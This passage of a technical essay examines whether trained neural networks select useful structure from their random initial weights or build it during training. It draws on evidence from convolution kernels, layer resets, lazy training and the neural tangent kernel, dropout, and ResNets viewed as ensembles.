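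The calculation assumes that similarity in weights is a fair test, but random kernels are often useful without resembling any of the templates. The calculation does rule out the possibility that the patterns seen in AlexNet after training were already recognizable before training.

### Similar kernels in separately trained networks

Krizhevsky and colleagues split AlexNet's first layer between two processors. They reported that in every run, one half learned mostly colourless kernels and the other mostly coloured ones, regardless of the random starting weights, though which processor learned which kind varied. If training picked its kernels from a random stock, we might expect the results to vary with the stock.

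In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues propose that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. The most systematic evidence comes from depthwise convolutions, which many recent image classifiers use. A depthwise convolution applies a single grid of weights to each input channel, and a separate pointwise convolution then computes weighted sums of the channels at each pixel. The spatial patterns are easier to see because each channel has one grid instead of hundreds.

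Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected more than a million trained kernels in each of two sizes. They trained a small network to compress each kernel to a single number and reconstruct it from that number, and found that most kernels fell into about ten groups. Many had a bright centre and a dark surround, or the reverse. Others were cross-shaped or detected edges. Neuroscientists use similar patterns to model cells in the visual systems of mammals.

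In one version of ConvNeXt V2, a recent convolutional network, 97% of kernels fitted these groups, compared with 81% in HorNet and 57% in ConvMixer. Babaiee and colleagues subtracted each 7×7 kernel's average weight, then counted the kernel as fitting if its cosine with one of 10,000 reconstructed patterns was more than about 0.7. By the formula above, at most about one random kernel in 9,000 would pass this test. The ConvNeXt network has 6,624 kernels of this size, so we would expect no more than one to pass before training, whereas nearly all passed after training.

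The team trained another network, EfficientNet-B4, from two different random starts. The mix of patterns in each layer was similar in both runs and resembled that of a fully trained public version. The comparison covers only the proportions of each pattern, so the starting weights could still determine which kernels become edge detectors and which become spot detectors.

The kernels can also be moved between networks. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025), the same team trained a ConvNeXt on ImageNet's artificial objects, moved its depthwise kernels to a new network, froze them, and trained the other weights on natural objects. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as for a network that had learned its own kernels. It was still 86.9% when the team filled every layer with copies of the kernels from the first three layers. In another test, a ConvNeXt identified breeds of cats and dogs with 55.5%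 accuracy using kernels that a HorNet had learned from photographs of food, compared with 52.4% using kernels from a ConvNeXt trained on the pets themselves.

The deeper kernels of ordinary convolutions look unstructured to the eye, and in 2014 Yosinski and colleagues found that the deeper layers of an AlexNet-like network transferred poorly between artificial and natural objects. But when Babaiee's team repeated the test with a ResNet-50, the network kept 92.5% of its accuracy with all its convolutional layers transferred. *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) also found structure in ordinary kernels. The grids for different input channels are often scaled versions of one pattern, so a single pattern explains much of the variation within a kernel. In a random kernel with 512 input channels, the best single pattern would explain only about 14%.

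### Eight kernels for a whole network

*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025) reduced the set much further. Babaiee's team started with 50 candidate patterns and repeatedly removed the one whose removal did the least harm, until only essential ones remained. A second search around the best candidates left eight. The team then replaced every 7×7 kernel in trained networks with the closest match of the form *ax + b*, where *x* is one of the eight patterns and *a* and *b* can be any numbers.

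| Network | Original kernels | Original accuracy | Eight chosen kernels | Eight random kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 82.8% | 0.09% |
| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5% | 78.1% | 1.0% |

None of these networks was trained further, so the last column shows only that the learned kernels are nothing like random ones, not how well a network could learn to use random kernels. The HorNet result is notable because the search for the eight used only ConvNeXt V2 Tiny.

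Babaiee and colleagues trained new networks with the eight kernels frozen and only a constant added to each. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.7% accuracy this way, compared with 82.5% from normal training with the same recipe. The frozen kernels helped considerably on small datasets, for example raising a smaller ConvNeXt's accuracy on pet breeds from 36% to 66%.

This partly supports the golden ticket view, because it shows that a network can work very well with a fixed set of spatial kernels and learn only how to use them. But the researchers extracted these kernels from trained networks, and a random draw of 7×7 kernels will practically never contain this set. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) replaced the extracted kernels with ones calculated from a formula for smoothing an image and taking differences between neighbouring pixels. A reduced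 ConvNeXt with the calculated kernels was almost as accurate as one with learned kernels.

### Networks with random kernels

Networks can do well even with random kernels. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues found that random kernels worked almost as well as learned ones in small networks that classified photographs from the Caltech-101 dataset. The networks had fixed steps that took absolute values, adjusted contrast and pooled the outputs from neighbouring positions. Saxe and colleagues gave a partial explanation in 2011. Even with random kernels, some combinations of convolution and pooling respond selectively to certain spatial frequencies and tolerate small shifts of the image. Much of the useful structure in such a network comes from its design rather than its particular random weights.

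Yosinski and colleagues found that this result largely doesn't carry over to a deeper network trained on ImageNet. Accuracy fell quickly when they froze the first one or two layers at random values, and it was close to chance when they froze three or more, even though the layers above were still trainable. This agrees with the result from the frozen ResNet of Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, in which training only the output layer achieved almost nothing.

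Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, found much better results when random kernels were combined with trained weights. They froze every kernel larger than a single pixel and trained everything else, including the pointwise convolutions. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 lost 35 percentage points compared with normal training, but ResNet-50, MobileNet and several similar networks lost only 3 to 8. Unlike ResNet-18, which mostly lacks pointwise convolutions, the networks that did well all have them after their spatial convolutions, so they can learn to mix the random outputs at every level.

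The ResNet-50 result is probably the best evidence for the standard claim in this area. The networks learned spatial kernels when these were trainable, but were almost as accurate when the kernels were frozen. Learned edge detectors can therefore add only a few points of accuracy. However, the frozen kernels contain slightly less than half of ResNet-50's weights, and training could still change the rest.

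### Why mixing builds a new kernel

The formula for mixing shows what those trained weights can do. Suppose that *n* random kernels K₁, …, Kₙ act on the same input X, and a pointwise convolution adds their outputs with trained weights aⱼ. Writing ∗ for sliding a kernel across the input, we have

Σⱼ aⱼ (Kⱼ ∗ X) = (Σⱼ aⱼ Kⱼ) ∗ X.

The mixture behaves exactly like one kernel whose weights are the weighted sum of the random ones. For a small example, take kernels that are one pixel high and three pixels wide, and suppose the random draw gives

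K₁ = (0.4, 0.3, −0.1), K₂ = (0.3, −0.3, 0.7), K₃ = (−0.5, 0.9, 0.1).

None of these has a cosine similarity above 0.7, in absolute value, with the edge detector (−1, 0, +1), but −2K₁ + K₂ + K₃ equals it.

Training produced the edge detector by setting the coefficients to −2, 1 and 1, so it would be misleading to say that it found one among the three random kernels. With other coefficients, the same kernels produce a blur, a spot detector or any other pattern three pixels wide. Any three kernels would work as long as none is a weighted sum of the others, which is almost certain for random ones.

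It takes *d* random kernels to build every possible kernel with *d* weights by mixing. The best mixture of a smaller number, *n*, has an average squared cosine of *n*/*d* with any given target. A cosine of 0.9 therefore takes about 0.81*d* random kernels, or roughly 294 for a kernel like AlexNet's. Without mixing, finding a single random kernel that matches the target this well would take about 10¹³² tries.

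Gavrikov and Keuper tested pure mixing by adding a pointwise convolution directly after each spatial one. They also multiplied the number of random kernels by a factor E. Each 3×3 kernel has nine weights per input channel, and a layer with as many outputs as inputs has E random kernels per input channel. The best mixture should then have a cosine of about √(E/9) with a given target until E reaches 9, when mixing the random kernels can produce any target. The table compares this calculation with the accuracy of a ResNet-18d on ImageNet.

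| Random kernels | Typical best cosine with a target | Accuracy, random kernels frozen | Accuracy, all kernels trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added mixing | – | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| E = 1 | 0.33 | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| E = 8 | 0.94 | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| E = 64 | 1 | 72.5% | 71.9% |

The frozen network catches up at about the point where its mixtures can imitate any kernel. By then it has nearly as many trained coefficients as an ordinary network has kernel weights, since E = 8 means eight coefficients for every nine weights. At E = 64 it has about seven times as many. Although the individual kernels stay frozen, training still determines the combined kernels that the network uses.

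Larger kernels need more mixing because they have more weights. A 9×9 kernel has 81 per input channel, so E must reach 81 before every pattern is possible. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the gap between frozen and trained kernels grew with kernel size and closed as the researchers raised E. They also noticed that trained 9×9 kernels vary mostly near the centre, while mixtures of random ones vary evenly across the grid and remain blurrier.

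Mixing can also improve accuracy slightly. A small ResNet with frozen kernels and E = 128 reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.6% for the normal network. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that random kernels prevent the layer from collapsing into a few repeated patterns, which would reduce overfitting. If so, part of the kernels' usefulness comes from their variety rather than from a few lucky ones.

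Pure mixing does not fully explain ResNet-50's good result. That network normalizes the random outputs and replaces negative values with zero before it mixes them, so the equation above no longer holds exactly. Even if it did, the 64 random kernels in the first block, with 576 weights each, could build only one ninth of the possible directions. The network probably uses the random features themselves there, as a trained readout does, but with trained layers before and after every random one. Depthwise networks complicate the explanation further because each random kernel acts on a different channel. A pointwise convolution before the random kernels can send the same signal to several of them, and another one afterwards can combine the results. MobileNet has both, which may be why it performs well with frozen kernels.

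### How much of the view the detectors refute

AlexNet's edge and colour kernels and ConvNeXt's 7×7 patterns were not present in the random initial weights, so training must have shaped them. This refutes the selection claim for these detectors. Their similarity across separate runs suggests that the images and the task largely determine their final form.

A weaker version of the view is that every random kernel slightly resembles some edge or colour pattern, and that training strengthens the resemblance. This is plausible, and it would explain how the same training procedure turns neighbouring kernels into different detectors. But if a kernel's cosine similarity to that pattern starts at 0.4 or less and ends near 1, most of its final pattern comes from training. The starting weights then only influence which detector the kernel becomes, rather than supplying the detector.

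The stock claim is still true, but in a more limited sense. Random 3×3 grids do include some edge detectors, and trained layers can make use of random kernels of any size by combining them. ResNet-50 lost only a few points of accuracy when it relied on random kernels in this way. The counterexample therefore shows that ordinary training builds spatial features, but not that every layer needs to learn its own.

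## How far ordinary training moves a network from its random start

Training can rebuild a layer almost completely, as the kernels in AlexNet and ConvNeXt show, but it may not rebuild every layer. If the selection claim is right about most of a network, the lower layers should end training close to their initial random weights, and the upper layers should hold most of what the network has learned. One way to check is to reset one layer at a time to its initial weights after training.

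### Putting a layer back to its start

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained image classifiers and then replaced the weights of a single layer. In one test they restored the layer's starting weights, and in another they drew new random weights from the same distribution. They then measured accuracy without further training. In the 2022 journal version, Zhang and colleagues call a layer "robust" if restoring its starting weights barely lowers accuracy, and "critical" if doing so lowers accuracy to about the level of guessing.

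The simplest network had three hidden layers of 256 units and classified MNIST digits. Resetting the trained first layer to its starting weights greatly reduced accuracy, while resetting any other layer this way made little difference. Giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to chance.

The VGG networks, trained on CIFAR-10, had more critical layers, but these were again at the bottom and the robust ones at the top. In ResNets the critical layers were spread out. A ResNet is divided into stages made of blocks, and most blocks add their output to an unchanged copy of their input, carried by a "skip connection". The first block of each stage has no unchanged copy, because it changes the image size and the number of channels. These first blocks tended to be critical. Most of the others could be reset to their starting weights or given new random ones with little harm, probably because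 the copied signal dominates what the block adds. The output layer could be reset to its starting weights but not given new random ones.

In the plain networks, this is close to the reverse of upper-layer selection. The network needed the bottom layer's trained weights, but the output layer could be reset to its initial random weights.

A small example shows why a trained network can still work when a layer is reset to its initial random weights, but fail when that layer is given new random ones. Suppose an output layer starts with weights of +0.5 and −0.3 on two hidden units. A positive total means "dog" and a negative total means "cat". Training makes the first unit respond to dogs and the second to cats, and moves the output weights to +0.9 and −0.8. Restoring +0.5 and −0.3 changes no answer as long as only one unit responds to each image. New random weights of −0.4 and +0.6 would reverse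 every answer. The lower layer has adapted to the initial random weights above it, much as the trained embeddings in Zhong and Andreas's transformers adapted to a random stack.

When Zhang and colleagues widened the MNIST network, its upper layers became more robust. They suggest that in a wide network the bottom layer is enough, and the rest can act as random projections. This supports the stock claim for the upper layers. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet many blocks of the smaller ResNets became critical. The table gives error rates on ImageNet and leaves out the first block of each stage.

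| Network | Normal training | One block restored to its start (average) | All these blocks left untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 32.8% | 33.8% | 36.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% |

Zhang and colleagues trained these networks without batch normalization, so the error rates are higher than usual. When they added batch normalization, the pattern of robust and critical layers was still clear.

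A robust layer may still have learned something. In an MNIST network with five hidden layers, resetting all the layers above the first at once ruined the result, although the network could tolerate a reset of about half its layers if these were alternate layers. The remaining trained layers can evidently compensate for one reset layer, but not when every layer above the first is reset. Robust layers also had not always stayed near their starting weights. In the MNIST network, how far a layer had moved had no obvious relation to whether it tolerated a reset. In VGG-16 the robust upper layers had moved less on average, and in ResNets the relation was weak.

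### Which layers settle first

The order in which layers learn also matters, since the upper layers can only select among features that the lower ones provide. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) compared each layer partway through training with the same layer at the end. They recorded every unit's outputs on a set of images and kept the directions that explained 99% of the variation. They then found the linear combinations of the two sets of outputs that were most correlated, and averaged those correlations. An average of 1 means that the two versions of the layer carry the same information, even if different units carry it.

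In a convolutional network and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the layers near the input reached their final form first, and the later layers broadly followed in order, except for the very top ones. Raghu and colleagues used this to save computation by stopping the training of layer ℓ in an L-layer network after a fraction ℓ/L of the total training time. The resulting networks were slightly more accurate on new images.

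For much of training, the upper layers work with lower-layer features that have almost stopped changing. This resembles training a readout on fixed features, and it is the best-supported part of the selection claim here. But earlier training produced these features. Lower layers also settle first partly because an upper layer's outputs depend on every layer below it and can't fully settle until those layers have.

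### Resets in transformers

*Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) measured how far each part of a transformer trained to translate could move back towards its starting weights before performance suffered. The most important parts were those nearest the input and output, namely the lower layers of the encoder, which reads the original sentence, and the upper layers of the decoder, which writes the translation. The less important parts could be identified early in training, and rewinding them to earlier weights and training again improved the translations.

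*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) tested a 12-layer GPT-2 by giving new random weights to the MLP in one layer at a time. This hurt the model most in the first layer and less in deeper ones. The paper attributes the difference partly to skip connections, which carry the signal past the randomized MLP, as in ResNets. A deep MLP that tolerates random weights may therefore contribute little on its own, and its random version need not be useful.

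### Lazy training

A reset test shows whether the network depends on what a layer learned, but not whether the layer's units came to respond to new patterns. We can check for new responses by comparing the trained network with a simple prediction of how small weight changes should affect it.

Let f(x; θ) be the network's output for input x and weights θ, and let θ₀ be the starting weights. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. For small enough changes,

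f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

This first-order expansion is linear in the weights but can be a complicated function of x. In lazy training, the weights move little enough that the approximation stays accurate throughout training. The gradients act as a fixed set of features, one per weight, and training only sets how much of each to add. In feature learning, the weights move too far for the approximation to hold.

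For the network with one hidden layer, the right-hand side becomes

f(x; θ₀) + Σⱼ Δaⱼ φ(wⱼ · x) + Σⱼ aⱼ φ′(wⱼ · x) (Δwⱼ · x),

where Δ marks the change in a weight and everything else keeps its starting value. The factor φ′ is 1 if the unit's total is positive and 0 if it is negative. The sum with Δaⱼ is a trained readout on random features. The sum with Δwⱼ adds something that a frozen hidden layer lacks, since it lets the incoming weights change too, but only for inputs that already switched the unit on.

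If training raises the second incoming weight of the XOR unit with weights (+0.5, −0.4) by 0.3 and leaves its output weight unchanged, the approximation is exact for all four inputs. If training instead raises the second weight by 0.6, to +0.2, the unit starts to respond to (0, 1) with an output of 0.2. The approximation still gives 0 because the unit was off for that input at the start. This new response is a simple case of feature learning.

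### Why width can make training lazy

Suppose a network has *m* hidden units, with starting weights of ordinary size, and divides their sum by √m:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ · x).

In a network with *m* hidden units, each output weight's effect on the result is scaled by 1/√m, so gradient descent changes that weight by an amount proportional to 1/√m. The resulting effect per unit is proportional to 1/m, and the *m* effects add up to a change of ordinary size in the output. With a million hidden units, each weight needs to move only about a thousandth of its typical size, and few units change which inputs switch them on.

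In 2018, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler described what happens as the width goes to infinity. Training becomes equivalent to a kernel machine whose measure of similarity is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that in the infinite-width limit, the neural tangent kernel does not depend on the random draw of initial weights, although the network's starting output still does. The lottery metaphor fits this limit poorly because every random start supplies equally good features.

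Networks of finite width follow the approximation less exactly. A theorem in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) bounds the difference between the outputs of a wide network and its linear approximation by a constant times (log n)ᶜ/√n, where *n* is the width and *c* is a constant. The bound holds throughout training but assumes a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values. In practice, according to *Position* (2026), networks match the approximation best early in training. The match improves with width and worsens as the features change.

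### When wide networks learn features

Width matters less than it first appears. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any trainable model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and its designer multiplies that output by a large number α. The weights then have to move only by an amount proportional to 1/α to reach the same target. For squared error, their test for laziness is that

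κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here *y* is the target, Df is the slope of the output with respect to the weights, and D²f measures how quickly that slope changes. Training is lazy if the network can reach the target before the slope has changed much.

For a network with one hidden layer that multiplies the sum of its *m* units by α(m), they show that κ is on average at most proportional to

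1/√m + 1/(m α(m)).

With α(m) = 1/√m, both terms shrink as the network widens, so training becomes lazy. With α(m) = 1/m, the second term stays at 1, and the hidden units can keep changing at any width. Chizat and colleagues tested both scalings on inputs with 100 coordinates, using a network with three hidden units as the target. As the trained network grew wider, its error on new examples was high with 1/√m and stayed relatively close to zero with 1/m. Whether adding units helped or hurt therefore depended on the scaling factor, which doesn't affect how many candidate subnetworks the network contains.

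Yang and Hu extended this to deep networks in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). They considered every rule in which each layer's multiplier, the size of its starting weights and the learning rate vary as powers of the width. If training under such a rule is stable and changes the network, an infinitely wide network either learns features or behaves like a kernel machine, but not both. The scaling that most engineers used leads to kernel behavior, so an ordinary network would become lazy if it were wide enough. Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parametrization, or µP, which keeps features changing at any width. On a word-embedding task and a test of learning characters from a few examples, the infinite-width limit of µP did better than both kernel methods and finite-width networks. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) proves a similar division for adaptive optimizers,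 which adjust the learning rate for each weight and are standard for language models.

Depth can also cause laziness. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total:

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + L^(−α) F_ℓ(h_ℓ),

where L is the number of layers. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue that with α = ½ a very deep model can end up with layers that learn only what their linear approximations allow, and that α = 1 prevents this. They trained language models with up to 1.9 billion parameters. Compared with µP, the α = 1 rule saved 11.8% of the computation for models of the best shape and 34.4% for models with 179 layers. Some of this gain comes from better tuning, since only α = 1 allowed the best learning rate for a shallow model to carry over to deep ones. Even so, the most efficient models were the ones whose scaling keeps every layer away from the lazy regime.

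Theory does not yet cover this practice. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives precise bounds on how transformers improve with size, but only for nearly lazy training. The bounds do not apply to µP or to training runs long enough to move the weights far.

### Tickets in the tangent space

Wentworth's doubts about ready-made dog detectors came with a proposed replacement. In the 2021 post *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, he keeps the idea that training chooses from a set fixed at initialization, but changes what the set contains. His "tickets" are all the functions of the form

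f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · Δθ,

one for every possible change Δθ. He calls this set the parameter tangent space. A large network has more weights than training examples, so many of these functions fit the data, and in Wentworth's account SGD in effect picks one of them at random. He based this on research suggesting that very large networks barely move during training, and added that he was not confident enough to bet against an expert.

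This version avoids some problems of the original. Unlike a strong ticket, a function in the tangent space is one that gradient descent can reach by making small changes to the weights. Selection no longer happens only in the upper layers, because Δθ includes the weights of every layer. This version no longer involves subnetworks.

The tangent space may contain too many functions to explain much. If the gradients at the training examples are linearly independent, then for any set of labels, even random ones, there is a Δθ that fits them. Wentworth made the same objection to masks, arguing that being able to turn a network into any circuit by masking it does not show that the network contained anything useful. The best defence of the tangent space is that gradient descent on the linear approximation, with squared error, reaches the solution with the smallest Δθ. This favours functions that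 need only small weight changes, and the starting weights determine which functions those are.

The proposal also depends on real networks staying close to their linear approximations. An April 2021 reply to *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* objected in its title that models of this kind "can't learn features". As a direct test, a commenter suggested finding the function in the tangent space with the lowest loss and checking whether it performs as well as the normally trained network.

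### Real networks and their linear approximations

Chizat and colleagues forced training to be lazy on CIFAR-10 by making two image classifiers seven or eight times wider and multiplying their outputs by 10 million. After training, the hidden units still switched on for the same inputs.

| Network | Training images, normal | Training images, lazy | New images, normal | New images, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
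| Wide VGG-11 | 99.9% | 61.0% | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18 | 99.4% | 55.0% | 91.0% | 56.7% |

The gap of about 30 percentage points on new images overstates the weakness of the tangent space. The lazy networks could not fit even their training images, because gradient descent makes some of the necessary changes extremely slowly. Another group reached 77.4% with a linearized network designed to avoid this problem. A different method that used random features and no feature learning reached 84.2%, well above the lazy networks in the table.

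Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, avoided slow training by calculating the tangent kernel's solution exactly. They defined the feature learning gap as the kernel's error on new examples minus the network's, given the same number of training examples. The gap depended heavily on the task. On "staircase" functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which build from simple terms to more complex ones, the network's error became orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's after about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet and its kernel did about equally well until they had about 10,000 examples.

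The CIFAR-10 result is the most favourable to Wentworth's version, because a fixed set of functions did as well as real training when data was limited. But CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and modern networks train on far more. If the staircase functions are representative, the network's advantage appears once it has enough data to identify which features are worth learning.

Göring and colleagues also found that the amount of feature learning is a poor measure of its value. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and again with shuffled ones, from which it could learn nothing useful about new images. The tangent kernel changed by a similar amount in both cases. So even if the weights moved a long way, the network may not have needed to learn new features.

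Some tasks seem to need feature learning. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) trained small networks to judge whether two symbols were the same. Networks that learned features developed hidden units that compared the two symbols directly, and with enough training symbols they reached the best possible accuracy on new symbols. The lazy networks could not form such units and relied on statistical associations instead, which required much more data and became less reliable as the inputs grew larger.

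Fixed features can still produce abilities that seem to require feature learning. One example is in-context learning, which language models often use to infer a task from a few examples in their input. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied a simple version with kernel machines, which have fixed features. In one experiment, each input contained seven examples of a linear rule and one new question, and the training data used only 16 rules. With a moderate amount of data, the kernel machine performed nearly as well as possible on rules it had never seen. Their theory predicts that with much more data, it would instead treat every question as an instance of one of the 16 training rules.

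Turnbull and Simon used a general-purpose kernel, not the tangent kernel of a trained transformer, and they note that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient. Still, their theory correctly predicted that making the training rules more statistically regular, without adding more rules, would delay when real transformers began to memorize them.

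## When one network behaves like an ensemble

The ensemble claim is that a network's parts, once trained, work as partly independent submodels whose errors partly cancel. The tests so far concern only where those parts come from.

### Averaging and selecting

For M models whose errors have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the formula for the variance of the average comes from adding up M variances and M(M − 1) covariances and dividing by M²:

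(1/M²) [Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M.

With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.2 and M = 10, this is 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28. With a hundred models it falls to 0.208, and it never falls below 0.2 however many are added. Ten such models therefore reduce variance about as much as 3.6 independent ones, and no number of them can reduce it more than five independent ones would.

| Number of models | Variance, ρ = 0 | Variance, ρ = 0.2 | Variance, ρ = 0.6 |
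|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The formula covers only errors that vary from model to model. If all the models err in the same direction, averaging does not remove that shared error, which statisticians call bias.

An ensemble averages all its members, so bad ones make the result worse, while a lottery needs only one winner. If three models' errors on an example are +2, −1 and −0.7, their average is +0.1, which is better than the best single model. If the errors are +3, +2 and +0.1, the average is +1.7, and picking the best model would have worked far better. The golden ticket view draws on both ideas, but they lead to different expectations. A network that relies on one winning part should fail without it, while a network that averages many parts should get slightly worse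 with each one it loses.

### Dropout

Dropout is a training method that turns a network into an ensemble on purpose. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced it to improve accuracy on new examples. For each training example, the program leaves out each hidden unit with probability one half and trains the subnetwork that remains. A network with N hidden units has 2ᴺ such subnetworks, which share the same weights. After training, the program uses all the units but halves their outgoing weights.

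Halving the weights approximates an average over all the subnetworks. Suppose two hidden units contribute 2 and 1 to the output unit's total for some input. The four subnetworks have totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which average 1.5. The full network with halved weights also gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. With one hidden layer, halving the weights gives exactly the geometric mean of the subnetworks' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1.

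In deeper networks the shortcut is only approximate, but it works well. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2013) compared it with the exact average in small networks with 20 hidden units, where all 2²⁰ subnetworks, about a million, could be averaged. Across seven tasks, with 50 networks per task, the two methods showed no significant difference in error.

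Dropout reduced errors considerably. On the MNIST digits, the best earlier result for a standard network was 160 mistakes on 10,000 test images. Hinton and colleagues used dropout to reduce this to about 130, and to about 110 by also leaving out a fifth of the pixels. On ImageNet, dropout in one layer cut the error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%.

Averaging may not be the main reason dropout works. Warde-Farley and colleagues also trained 360 separate networks on MNIST, each with its own weights and a single dropout mask that never changed. The average of these networks had an error rate of 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for one network trained with dropout. The comparison favours dropout somewhat, because they had chosen the training settings for it and because 360 networks are far fewer than the 2ᴺ subnetworks available to dropout. Still, sharing weights seems to help, probably because each unit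 has to be useful alongside many different sets of other units.

Another of their experiments left out units at random in the same way, but adjusted the remaining weights to improve the whole ensemble's prediction instead of the current subnetwork's own. On average, this did no better than ordinary training. So the benefit depends on training each subnetwork to give the right answer by itself, not just on leaving out units at random.

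Unlike dropout, ordinary training rewards only the output of the whole network. Hinton and colleagues designed dropout because units in ordinary networks come to rely on particular other units to correct their mistakes. Dropout shows that one network can act as an ensemble, but its success suggests that ordinary networks are poor ensembles, at least when they are fully connected and trained on little data.

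### Deleting layers

Residual networks (ResNets) look more like ensembles even after ordinary training. Because of its skip connection, a block with input yᵢ₋₁ passes on

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁).

A signal in a residual network can go through each block or around it, so *n* blocks give 2ⁿ possible paths. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie proposed that these paths act as an ensemble, and tested the idea by damaging trained networks.

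Deleting any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. Deleting a single block from a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks made no noticeable difference, except for a modest loss when the block was one of the few that shrink the image. Deleting ten blocks at once raised the error rate from about 6% to about 20%, and deleting 20 did severe damage. Swapping blocks also increased the error gradually.

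The VGG result does not rule out an ensemble within each layer. Every signal in VGG passes through every layer, so deleting one layer breaks all the submodels.

Veit and colleagues also found that the ResNet's long paths contribute little to training. Most paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network using a random 23 of its 54 blocks for each batch of examples, so that the paths were mostly short. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

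If a deep ResNet works as a collection of shallow networks, a shallower network with more functions in parallel should perform about as well. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tests this with several parallel functions in each block. On CIFAR-10, a 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error rate of 6.42%, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two 110-layer ResNets with the same number of weights. An 8-layer network with 23 functions per block did worse, at 7.37%, so some depth was still necessary.

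In the published NIPS (2016) reviews of the paper by Veit and colleagues, several reviewers admired the experiments but thought the ensemble interpretation went too far. One pointed out that the 2ⁿ paths are separate only if the blocks are linear. For example, suppose the input is 1, the first block outputs −2, and the second block replaces negative values with zero. The second block receives 1 − 2 = −1 and outputs 0. If the signals 1 and −2 had travelled along separate paths, the second block would have output 1 for the first and 0 for the second, or 1 in total.

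Another reviewer offered the simpler explanation that the network survives deletions because each block's output is small compared with the sum of all the blocks' outputs. The reviewer also noted that an ensemble's members might behave like an "echo chamber" and all make the same predictions. Such an ensemble would survive the loss of a member, but averaging would gain little because ρ would be close to 1. The trained tickets that Evci and colleagues averaged, which shared a mask and starting weights, were close to being an ensemble of this kind.

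*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) explains the deletions differently. It proposes that the first block in each stage of a ResNet makes a rough estimate of some features and the later blocks refine it, so removing one block leaves a slightly rougher estimate. In a 50-layer ResNet, the blocks' average error relative to the final estimate was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, and the errors varied less in later blocks. This account also explains why the blocks that shrink the image matter more, since each begins a new set of features.

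In an ensemble, each member could perform the whole task alone, whereas a refining block only improves on what it receives. The deletion experiments fit both accounts. They show that no single block is essential, which is evidence against the idea that the network has one winning part, but they don't show that different paths make different mistakes.

### Splitting a trained network into parts

Measuring the mistakes of different parts requires a way to separate them. In 2018, Olson, Wyner and Berk, in *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, did this at the output of fully connected networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units. The output total is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units, with weights *w*ₘ. They looked for K sets of weights, αₘ₁ to αₘₖ, with

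αₘ₁ + αₘ₂ + … + αₘₖ = *w*ₘ for every unit *m*.

Each set of weights defines a part, and the parts add up to the original network. Each part can use only a random half of the units and must classify every training example correctly by itself. These conditions are all linear, so linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find weights that satisfy them if any exist.

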